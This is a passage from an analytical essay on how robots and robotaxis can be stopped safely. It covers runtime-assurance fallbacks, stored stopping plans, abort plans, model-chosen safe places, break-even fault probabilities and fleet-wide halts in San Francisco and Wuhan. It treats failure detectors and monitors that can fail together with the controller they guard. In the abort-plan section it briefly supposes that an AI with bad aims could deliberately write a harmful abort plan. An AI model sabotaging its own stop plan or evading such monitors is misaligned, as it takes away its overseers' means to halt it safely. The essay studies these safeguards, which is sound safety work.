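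There is less evidence about robots. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines failure detectors that read the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. Clutter, unfamiliar objects and changed lighting can make the robot fail and can also delay or prevent the detector's warning. Putting the detector in a separate network would not remove every shared cause of failure. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that diverse AI systems still fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. For a robot, this could be images from a dirty camera.

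These results make it unsafe to assume independence, but they do not show what share of a robot's failures would have a common cause. In most of these studies, the language models all answered the same question. A fallback has a different job from the controller, so the errors of those two might overlap less.

Researchers could measure the overlap directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats independence as a property of a pair of systems and proposes a ratio to measure it in software security. The ratio compares how often a checker misses the flaws of the system it checks with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. For a robot, researchers could start the fallback just after the controller makes a mistake and compare the fallback's failure rate with its rate at ordinary moments. In the worked example, these rates are 10.9% and 1%, a ratio of about 11. The stoppability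 experiments with the Unitree G1 sampled states from runs of a normal task, so they measured something closer to the rate at ordinary moments.

### Ending a task without being able to perform it

A fallback can need less competence than the system it guards, because it only has to end a task, not perform it. The regress depends on the assumption that every safeguard needs as much. A robot that cooks dinner has to interpret a recipe, judge when the onions are done and remember who dislikes garlic. To end the task, it only has to turn off the heat, put down what it is holding and move away. It is acceptable for the robot to do this slowly and to ruin the dinner. Many other tasks can end the same way, so the fallback has far fewer things to learn than the controller.

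The regress ends if each safeguard is simpler than the system it guards, until one is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The scripted hold in Liu and colleagues' experiment is an extreme example, and the Space Shuttle's backup software is a less extreme one. According to *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), the Shuttle's four main computers ran the same software, so one design error could have affected all of them, and a fifth ran independently written backup software. The paper suggests pairing neural networks with a simpler rule-based system in a similar way.

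Simplicity can also solve the mathematical problem of correlated failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider two systems, A and B, either of which can bring a machine to a safe state. A is complex, while B is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain, engineers cannot assume that A and B fail independently, but they can use a cautious upper limit:

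chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B is not perfect

If B has no faults, the machine always reaches a safe state, so both systems can fail only if B has a fault and A fails. The limit therefore doesn't assume that their failures are independent, and it holds even if a faulty B would fail every time A does. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that B is perfect, the limit is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

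"Perfect" here means that B always does what its specification requires. Engineers might be able to show this for a program that holds the arm still, but if the arm were pressing a hot iron onto a shirt, the program would keep the iron there. The section "Ways to prepare the stop before it is needed" discusses how to build simple, verified fallbacks, but these don't remove the need to decide which ending suits the situation.

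That decision takes some understanding, though less than the task itself. A cautious default often helps. For example, a fallback that can't tell whether a pan is hot can treat it as hot. But caution can't determine whether to lift a hand or keep it still, because lifting is right for the iron but wrong for the lid on a burning pan.

Sensors that work differently from the controller's vision could partly solve this problem. An infrared thermometer can detect a hot surface without recognising the object, so it could warn the fallback about the black glass hob. Ghanem makes a similar point about software, where conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. But a thermometer would detect heat under both the iron and the lid, so the fallback would still need to recognise the object, which the controller may have misidentified in an unfamiliar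 kitchen.

For some work, ending the task safely takes nearly as much skill as doing it. If a robot has taken apart a gas pipe, it can leave the kitchen safe only by shutting off the supply or putting the pipe back together. If someone else needs the gas that evening, the robot has to reassemble the pipe. A robot halfway through moving a patient from a bed to a chair has to finish the transfer or reverse it, and either takes almost all the skill it needed to begin. A fallback for these tasks would have to be nearly as capable as the controller, so the regress remains a problem.

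## Ways to prepare the stop before it is needed

Premises 4 and 5 concern what a robot can do at the moment of a stop. Much of the difficult work can happen earlier, while the main controller is running normally, so that the fallback only has to carry out an existing plan. Engineers and alignment researchers have developed several ways to do this, which differ in what the manufacturer fixes in advance and what still has to work when someone presses the stop button.

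### A simple fallback that takes over early

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted controller run a machine for as long as a trusted one could still take over and keep it safe. The best-known design is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler fallback, which engineers have verified beforehand, can keep the machine safe but may do its job badly or not at all. A decision module checks each action that the complex controller proposes and hands control to the fallback if the action would break a switching rule. The fallback can be as simple as the predefined roll and pull-up that Auto GCAS uses to stop fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

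*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states that determine when to switch to the fallback. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is also recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can keep the machine in admissible states from then on. A robot rolling quickly towards a staircase is still in an admissible state just before the edge, but that state is not recoverable because the fallback cannot brake in time. The decision module therefore has to switch while the machine is still in a recoverable state, which is usually before anything has visibly gone wrong.

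The switch also needs a margin, because the module checks only at intervals. If the robot moves at a steady speed v, the fallback brakes at rate a and the checks are a time Δt apart, the module may let the complex controller continue only if the distance to the edge is at least:

v²/2a + vΔt

A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If the controller checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels another 0.10 m between checks, so the fallback has to take over at any check where the robot is less than 0.35 m from the edge. At 0.30 m, the fallback can still stop the robot if it takes over immediately. If it waits for the next check, the robot will be 0.20 m from the edge and will go over, because it needs 0.25 m to stop.

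The set of recoverable states can vary with context. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Before deployment, they calculated the recoverable states for each range of curvature and each of two fallbacks. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and counts a state as recoverable only if it is recoverable for every curvature the robot might meet during the recovery. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, and the system kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults. The rule is predefined and accounts for context, but the only context it uses is curvature, a single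 number, and the guarantee covers only the range of curvature chosen at design time.

Simplex reduces the number of parts that people have to trust, but according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), its guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that engineers must examine shared sensors, power supplies and processors as possible sources of common-cause failure.

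A related safeguard for general-purpose robot models corrects each action instead of handing over control. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, added this kind of safety layer to Octo, a general-purpose model, and used it to control a robot arm playing air hockey. With the layer, the arm kept to every constraint, such as not hitting the table. Without it, the arm broke the constraints badly, even though Octo had learned from safe demonstrations. However, the layer requires each constraint as a formula. Tölle and colleagues describe writing these formulas for every scene as demanding, and they regard a more general concept of safety as an open research question.

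The kitchen robot can recover while carrying the pan only if its fallback can get the oil to a safe place. If the fallback can only hold still and there is a child in the room, the last recoverable moment is before the robot lifts the pan, so the decision module has to forbid lifting it. A more capable fallback would make lifting the pan acceptable, but engineers would first have to verify that fallback for all the situations involving pans, worktops and children that it might face.

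### A new stopping plan in every cycle

A self-driving car can repeatedly prepare a new stopping plan as it drives and check each one against the traffic around it. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff calculate that ten other road users, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each measurement give about 10⁸² distinct situations, too many to check beforehand. The manufacturer therefore specifies in advance a procedure for checking plans instead of a list of stops.

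In each cycle, the car's ordinary planner proposes a movement. The safety layer takes the first part of it and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, a path that brings the car to a safe state. It then calculates every position that other road users could lawfully reach and checks that the car would not overlap with any of them. If the check succeeds, the car may drive the first part of the proposal, and the layer stores the attached plan. Otherwise the car carries out the plan it stored in the previous cycle. Three cycles on a motorway might go like this:

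| Cycle | The planner proposes | Stopping plan attached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow the car ahead | Brake to a standstill behind it | The check succeeds; the car drives on and stores this plan |
| 2 | Move closer, ready to overtake | Swerve onto the hard shoulder and brake | The check succeeds; the new plan replaces the old one |
| 3 | Pull out into the left lane | None found, because a motorcycle could already be there | The car swerves onto the shoulder and brakes |

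The plan from cycle 2 begins where the movement approved in that cycle ends, so the car reaches the plan's starting point just when it needs the plan. The plan is also still valid, because the layer checked it against everything the other vehicles could lawfully do, including what they have done since. Pek and colleagues expect the next cycle to produce a new plan in most cases, so that the car rarely has to use the stored one.

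A car that starts with a safe plan will therefore always have one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) adds the condition that the regions the layer calculates for other road users must be exact or too large.

At the moment of stopping, the car needs only the stored plan and the controller that follows it. Pek and colleagues keep the plan in redundant memory, so the car can still use it if the computer that made it has a fault. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Althoff's group tested the method on dangerous urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, using a planner that was unaware of other road users. The car still executed only safe trajectories. Althoff said in a TUM press release (2020) that the safety layer did not make the driving worse in simulation. This is good evidence against premise 4 for collisions on roads,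 because a much simpler system could bring the car to a safe stop even when the planner could not be trusted.

The method depends on short stopping plans, because the area that other people might occupy grows with time. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle stops are more comfortable but take longer, so a car limited to them will drive too cautiously.

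The problem is much worse in a kitchen. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same cycle to robot arms. It allows for any human movement within set limits, such as a top speed of 1.6 m/s for each body part. If the arm can brake in 0.3 seconds, a hand can move about half a metre in that time, which leaves the arm plenty of room to work. But if the robot needs five seconds to put down a pan, a child could cover 8 m, more than the length of most kitchens, so no plan for putting the pan down would pass the check. Thumm and colleagues avoid long plans by treating a fully stopped arm as safe, but that assumption is in dispute for a robot holding hot oil.

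### Stopping after the electronics have failed

A stored plan usually needs a working computer and motors to carry it out. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, aims to make a car brake appropriately even after losing all its electronics, for instance because of a lightning strike. Full braking is not always the best response, because it could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway slip road at 60 km/h or leave the car on a railway crossing.

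A design from engineers in and around Karlsruhe separates deciding how hard to brake from braking. While the electronics work, a planning unit predicts the traffic and sets a hydraulic valve to the best braking pressure in case the electronics fail in the next quarter of a second or less. It repeats this throughout the journey. The electronics also send a regular signal that keeps a second valve closed. If the signal stops, that valve opens and releases stored hydraulic pressure onto the brakes. The first valve stays in its last position, which determines how hard the car brakes until it stops.

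In the railway crossing example, the right valve setting changes as the car approaches, from one that would stop it before the tracks to one that would stop it beyond them. The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to move between the two, and a failure during that time could stop the car on the tracks. Beyerer and colleagues therefore added another valve, which applies a constant setting such as full braking while the first one moves.

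On a test track, the hydraulic prototype stopped a car from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, and repeated stops with the same setting differed by at most 6 m. The researchers tested the planning unit separately, in simulated traffic. They had not yet built the lock that would hold the steering wheel in position, and they give no estimate of how many accidents the system would prevent.

Even so, the design is a clear counterexample to premise 4. Choosing the right braking pressure takes an understanding of the traffic, but the car uses that understanding before the failure and afterwards needs only valves and fluid. The stop also adapts to the situation, unlike an ordinary power cut. But the valve stores only one number, while putting down a pan takes a sequence of movements with corrections along the way. For that, the robot would still need power, working joints and probably its sense of touch.

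### Why checking a plan is easier than finding one

Checking a stopping plan can take much less computation than finding one, because the checker has to follow only one course of action to its end. If a plan has ten steps with five options at each, there are nearly ten million possible plans, but checking one means examining only ten steps. The check also doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each part of a car's planning software generates its own fail-safe trajectory, and a separate verifier can reject any trajectory that overlaps with the worst-case positions of other road users.

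A checker can therefore be much simpler than a planner. Pek and colleagues' prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code, short enough for companies to use tools that prove the code correct. This helps with the regress of safeguards, because the last one can be a program that engineers have checked thoroughly.

The advantage shrinks when the checker has to recognise what things are. To approve a plan for the pan, it has to confirm that the route is clear, that the surface is heat-proof and that the child can't reach it. Geometry is enough to check the route, but a checker that uses only geometry would accept the black glass hob, since it is flat, empty and within the robot's reach. Recognising a hob requires a trained vision model, which might make the same mistake as the planner. Following the plan step by step is still easy, but judging the last step is as hard for the checker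 as it was for the planner.

Manufacturers could make part of this judgement a simple measurement again, for example by supplying a heat-proof mat with a printed marker, which the owner keeps at the back of the worktop. The checker would then only have to find the marker and confirm that nothing is on the mat. The mat would serve the same purpose as an emergency bay on a motorway, provided the family leaves it in place.

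### Abort plans that the AI prepares itself

Some tasks start processes that continue after the AI has stopped, and a stopping trajectory for the AI's own body does not stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 alignment wiki entry *Abortable plans* gives the example of an AI told to paint a car pink. It first builds tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. If someone presses a shutdown button, the AI takes no further action, but the machines may carry on. To support an abort button, the AI designs the machines so that it can make them all quietly destroy themselves at any time, with very little further effort. The part of the plan already carried out and the abort must together have as little effect on the world as possible.

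In the kitchen, the robot would prepare a way to stop before starting a task. It might set the hob's timer before lighting the gas, so that the gas shuts off even if the robot never returns, and clear a space for the pan before lifting it. The manufacturer requires only that every task have an abort plan, which makes this approach far more flexible than a list of stops. Some tasks pass through a stage with no low-impact way out, such as when a patient is between the bed and the chair. The robot then has to find another method, such as using a hoist that can hold the patient's weight by itself, or decline the task.

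The planner that people distrust also writes the abort plan, and how much this matters depends on when the planner goes wrong. If the planner crashes when the robot is halfway across the kitchen, the abort plan it made before the robot lifted the pan is unaffected. The same is true if an attacker takes over later and cannot alter the stored plan. But if the robot mistook the glass hob for a worktop when it planned the task, the abort plan contains the same mistake. An AI with bad aims could also deliberately write an abort plan that does harm.

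Preparation still helps in those cases, because it lets people check the planned stop in advance. The robot could shine a light on the place where it would put the pan and wait for the parent to agree. Most parents would notice that the light was pointing at a hob. They couldn't check this if the robot chose the place only after someone pressed the button. This works for an occasional dangerous task, but few people would look carefully at the hundredth request of the day.

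### Approved exits for each step

Factories can have people approve the exits instead. Abhinandan Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, recommends that automation teams define an approved exit for an autonomous robot that loses its authorisation to continue. Existing standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define some of these exits, though teams should verify what they cover. For the pan, the list might look like this:

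| Step when authorisation ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Hand on the handle, pan still on the hob | Turn off the hob, let go and move the hand away |
| Pan just above the hob | Put it back, then turn off the hob |
| Pan on its way across the kitchen | Continue to the reserved place on the worktop |
| Pan touching the worktop | Finish putting it down, then let go |

Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard. An owner may decide that a robot should no longer do a job even though it is working perfectly and acting safely. Premise 5 does not apply to such a stop, because nobody distrusts the robot's competence, and the robot can use all its abilities to leave the task tidily. Leaving this way is less dependable after a fault, because the robot may not know which step it is on or be able to carry out the exit.

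Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. The team should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. Random tests can miss brief dangers. If an exit fails during 1% of the task, 100 random withdrawals have a 37% chance of missing the problem, and 300 have a 5% chance. Letting go of a pan may take half a second of a one-minute task, so a tester should also interrupt each step separately.

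Defining an exit for each step suits a robot that repeats a known sequence, because someone can approve every exit before the work starts. It helps little when the owner describes a new task in a sentence and the robot works out the steps itself. The robot could propose an exit for each step, but if nobody reviews them, they are only the robot's own plans for aborting.

### Letting a model recognise the safe place

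A model that recognises objects could choose a stop in a room that no engineer has seen. CORE and FORTRESS use such models differently. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, which works out where a robot may go but does not choose a fallback. CORE gives a vision-language model camera images and general instructions to behave safely, and the model infers rules such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. CORE then marks the permitted areas on a map, and a mathematical filter adjusts the robot's speed and direction to keep it inside them.

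In 60 simulated trials, half of which directed the robot somewhere unsafe, CORE behaved correctly in 95%. A filter that only avoided obstacles managed 50%, because it prevented none of the unsafe movements. In 30 trials on a real Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded 86.6% of the time. The version of the model used took about 4.1 seconds to produce its rules, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 2 m. In some of the simulated failures, the model detected the danger too late. When no movement is acceptable, CORE can always command a speed of zero. Standing still works for a robot walking around a warehouse, but it doesn't solve the problem of the pan.

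*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that chooses where to go after an alarm, and tests it mainly on drones. Engineers write a broad strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, one model finds suitable roofs in the camera images, another lists hazards to avoid, such as people or high temperatures, and FORTRESS stores the results. When a separate monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS compares the surroundings with the stored hazards and plans a path to one of the stored roofs.

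This preparation moves the slow steps to before the alarm. On the drone, finding the roofs took 5.8 seconds and listing the hazards took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, judging hazards took about 0.01 seconds and planning the path took about 1.3 seconds. In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe plans more than 90% of the time. When it found none, unsafe objects or people occupied all the roofs.

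For the oil, an engineer could write "a clear, heat-proof surface out of a child's reach", and the robot could keep looking for such places as it worked. This comes closest to a fallback for open-ended tasks, because the manufacturer fixes a strategy and the robot fills in the details. But the robot still relies on a model to identify what is dangerous. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS classified 90% of scenes correctly with one language-processing model, but 73% and 66% with two others, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes. Ganai and colleagues also used fixed distances around hazards and mostly stationary goals. Both systems relied on AI models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need to be fast enough and to make different mistakes from the main controller.

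### Limits on the work, and handing over to a person

A manufacturer can also forbid any task for which it has not prepared a stop. Such operating limits help because refusing a task is easier than stopping it safely partway through. A robot that hasn't yet lifted the pan needs no skill to refuse, because the oil stays where it is.

The limits on a general-purpose robot can refer to hazards rather than tasks, because a list of permitted tasks would take away much of the point of having one. For example, the robot might refuse to hold anything hotter than 60 °C, any blade, or any part of a person's weight. These limits also cover tasks that nobody has thought of, and simple sensors can enforce some of the limits. If someone tells the robot to clear the hob and doesn't mention the hot oil, a thermometer in the gripper would still detect the heat. The limits fail when a hazard appears after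 the task has begun. A child may come in while the robot is carrying something heavy, or a pan that the robot is only watching may catch fire.

The robot can also hand over to a person, who brings understanding that the robot may lack but needs time to act. Beyerer and colleagues note that from SAE level 3, the lowest level of automation at which a driver may stop watching the road, an emergency system cannot rely on the driver to react in time. A remote operator has to connect, look around and then act. Cruise's staff were connected within five seconds of the crash in San Francisco. If an operator took five seconds to connect, 10 to understand the kitchen and 15 to put down the pan, the robot would have to keep the oil safe for half a minute, while a child moving at 1.6 m/s can cross a three-metre kitchen in about two seconds.

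Handover therefore needs a waiting position that stays safe long enough, such as holding the pan over the back of the worktop. It also needs an available person and, if that person is remote, a working connection. A limit could ensure that someone is available, for instance by allowing the robot to carry hot oil only when an adult is in the room.

### The six methods and the hot oil

| Method | Fixed in advance | Trusted at the stop | What happens to the oil |
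|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | The fallback, the states it can handle and the switching rule | Fallback, decision module and sensors | The robot may lift the pan only if the fallback can put it down |
| Renewed stopping plans | The checking procedure and the assumptions about how people move | The last checked plan and the controller that follows it | The route is checkable, but the surface may be unsuitable and the plan takes too long for a strict check |
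| Abort plans | The requirement that every task has one | The planner's earlier judgement and whatever carries out the abort | The robot clears a space first, but may choose the glass hob |
| Approved exits | An exit for each known step | The robot's record of which step it is on | Works for a rehearsed routine, not for an improvised one |
| Fallbacks chosen by a model | A broad strategy | The model's recognition of places and hazards, and the path planner | The robot can find a surface in a new kitchen, but sometimes a wrong one |
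| Operating limits and handover | The excluded hazards | The sensors that enforce the limits, or a person and the connection | The robot leaves the pan on the hob, or holds it until an adult takes it |

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off in safeguards for conversational AI that also applies to these methods. A safeguard can cover many situations but enforce its rules weakly, or cover few and enforce them strongly. The hydraulic brake is at the strong, narrow end, and FORTRESS is near the weak, broad end.

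A manufacturer could combine these methods. Before lifting the pan, the robot looks for a surface to put it down on, as FORTRESS looks for roofs. A thermometer and a geometric check rule out the unsuitable surfaces they can detect, and if no surface passes, the robot doesn't lift the pan. While carrying the pan, the robot stores a route to the chosen surface, and a separate fallback follows that route if someone presses the button. If the child comes close, the fallback pauses with the pan level, over the worktop if possible, and calls an adult.

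To see how much this could help, suppose that the robot picks a bad surface once in 100 times, that the checks miss one in ten of those errors, and that someone stops the robot once in every 1,000 trips with the pan. A stop would then end on a bad surface once in a million trips:

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three events are independent, which they may not be. An unfamiliar kitchen makes a bad choice more likely, makes the checks less reliable and gives the parent more reason to press the button. If whatever made the robot choose the glass hob also makes the parent stop it, the last factor is close to 1 instead of 1/1,000. The figure is then about one in 1,000 trips, so most of the protection has to come from the checks made before the lift.

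The combination also doesn't cover tasks that have no short, safe ending, such as lifting a frail man. The best preparation for such a task may be a rule about when to begin. For example, the robot would lift the man only if a hoist or a second person is already in place to take his weight.

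## Whether the stopped state must be safe, or only safer than carrying on

Premise 1 of the argument is that a useful stop must end in a safe state. In practice, people often accept a stop that is only safer than carrying on. If a robot lifting a frail man begins to twist his arm, a nurse will stop it even though he may fall, because letting it continue looks worse. Her stop is useful without ending in a safe state, so premise 1 is too strong. A weaker standard would fit her decision better, under which she should stop the robot whenever stopping has a lower expected harm than letting a possibly faulty controller continue.

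### The break-even chance of a fault

The person at the button rarely knows whether the controller is faulty. Let p be the chance that it is. Let S be the expected harm of stopping, C the expected harm of continuing if the controller is sound, and F the expected harm of continuing if it is faulty. Stopping is better when

S < pF + (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the break-even chance of a fault, above which the robot should stop:

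p* = (S − C) / (F − C)

The top of the fraction is the harm done by stopping a robot that was working properly, and the bottom is the extra harm a fault would do. The units cancel out, so only the relative sizes of the two harms matter. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Illustrative case | S | C | F | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying dishes to the sink | 2 | 0.1 | 50 | 3.8% |
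| Lifting a patient | 30 | 0.1 | 50 | 60% |
| Lifting a patient, where a faulty controller could set the ward on fire | 30 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

Suppose the controller is faulty in one of every 1,000 tasks, and an alarm goes off in 90% of faulty tasks and 1% of sound ones. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is about 8.3%. That is high enough to justify stopping the robot when it is handling the dishes, but during the lift it justifies stopping only if a fire is possible. Otherwise, the nurse should let the robot finish the lift and watch it closely.

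The formula also shows when a crude stop is good enough. At a 5% chance of a fault, continuing to carry the dishes has an expected harm of about 2.6, so stopping is right if its harm is 2 and wrong if its harm is 3. Where a fire is possible, continuing has an expected harm of about 500, and stopping would still be right if it did 16 times as much harm as estimated. A power cut fixed at the factory is therefore defensible where the worst case is very bad, because the decision hardly depends on what the robot is holding, but it is a poor rule for everyday faults. With a trigger set for the dishes, the robot would drop patients over minor doubts, and with one set for the ordinary lift, it would carry on through most faults in the kitchen.

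All this assumes that stopping does the same harm whether or not the controller is faulty, which isn't true if a common cause can make both the controller and the fallback fail. Suppose the harm from stopping the robot with the dishes is 2 if the controller is sound but 30 if it is faulty, because the same dirty camera misleads the fallback. For stopping to reduce the expected harm, the odds of a fault then have to exceed (2 − 0.1)/(50 − 30), or 0.095, which is a chance of 8.7% instead of 3.8%. If the fallback would do as much harm as the faulty controller, stopping doesn't reduce the expected harm, however likely a fault is.

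### "Minimal risk" and acceptable risk

The minimal risk condition of an automated car is already a comparative standard, because it requires only the least risky stop available. Stanford CIS (2022), an essay from the university's Center for Internet and Society, explains that SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, lets the condition vary with the failure, the operating limits and the conditions on the road. UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which implies an even weaker guarantee.

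Safety law applies a related idea to the whole machine. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, to an acceptable level, but not to zero. Under the common ALARP test ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a manufacturer must keep reducing a tolerable risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

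A machine can meet such a test even if some of its stops cause harm. If staff stop one lift in 1,000 and each stop causes harm of 30, stops add 0.03 to the expected harm of a lift, which is less than the 0.1 that a sound controller causes anyway. A hoist that reduced the harm of a stop from 30 to 2 would reduce expected harm by 0.028 per lift, and under ALARP the manufacturer would have to supply it unless its cost was grossly out of proportion to that reduction.

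A purely comparative standard is too easy on manufacturers, however. Stanford CIS gives the example of a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer and cannot tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best this car can do, but one with better backup sensors would have reached the shoulder. The essay therefore separates the "attainable" condition, which the system can reach in its present state, from the "expected" one, which depends only on the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings. Without that distinction, a car built to stop only in its lane would achieve its minimal risk condition every time. A household robot that can only freeze would likewise meet the standard, even if it froze while holding the hot oil.

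An operator deciding whether to press the stop button has to work with whatever fallback the robot has, so it makes sense for them to ask whether stopping is safer than carrying on. That comparison isn't enough to judge whether the manufacturer should have sold a robot with that fallback. For that, someone has to set a limit on how harmful a stop may be when the robot's body and surroundings would have allowed a safer one.

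### When hundreds of cars stop at once

The break-even formula treats each machine separately, which can be a serious mistake when many of them stop for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

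*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, has the best figures. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, almost two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

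Most of these stops probably only delayed other road users, but a few blocked emergency services. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another at the burning substation before more units could get through. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

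A simple queue shows why the harm from stopping rose so sharply. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars usually send 10, so hardly anyone waits. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are standing in the road, and the next one to ask will wait 10 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car.

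Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that the stopped robotaxis were also blocking each other, so freeing one might have meant moving another first. He thinks this is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. In the formula, the harm of a stop might be 2 when one car makes it and 30 when hundreds do. If there is a 10% chance that a car has misread the junction, it should stop if it is alone but carry on if the whole fleet is in the same position.

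At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, in what the police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A Chinese commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the halt to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Baidu had still not published a cause by September. If the commentary is right, the fallback worked as intended, but it stopped cars on ring roads and overpasses where other traffic did not expect it. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports no known injuries, although videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

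The halt also hurt the industry. Beijing suspended new permits a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026). Regulators allowed them again in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

Waymo's cars later stopped in San Francisco for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waiting used up the energy they needed to get out of the way, although it had seemed cautious. In November, the company paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

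Household robots might share a cloud service and a team of remote operators, so a lost connection could freeze every robot of one make. A family with an adult at home could take the pan from its robot and wait. A care home that used the same robots for lifting could have several patients in the air at once and too few staff to reach them all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews during an earthquake, flood or fire. A care home would also find it hardest to get extra help during such a disaster.

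### The comparison needs context too

The comparative standard doesn't require a safe final state, but someone still has to estimate S, C and F, which all depend on the scene. Two passengers in Wuhan were in cars that had stopped in the same way. One pressed the SOS button after ten minutes, reached customer service, opened the door and walked off, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's partial return. The other was on an elevated road and had to wait nearly two hours for the traffic police. A car that compares stopping with carrying on therefore needs to identify which kind of road it is on. Waymo's remedy after the power cut also relies on information about the car's surroundings. The company is giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively".

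A weaker form of Premise 2 therefore holds. Context matters little when the worst case far outweighs everything else, as with the fire on the ward, but it matters a great deal for ordinary faults. A person at the button can often take context into account, as a parent can who sees the pan and the child, whereas an automatic trigger can use only what the manufacturer gave it.

Manufacturers and regulators could at least learn how much harm stops cause on average, but much of the data is missing. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment the engineering society proposed to the UN rules in April, notes in its rationale that the text of the rules did not require a report when a car completed its fallback but stopped somewhere unsafe. San Francisco officials cannot see how long Waymo's cars stood still or where, because the company claims confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state.

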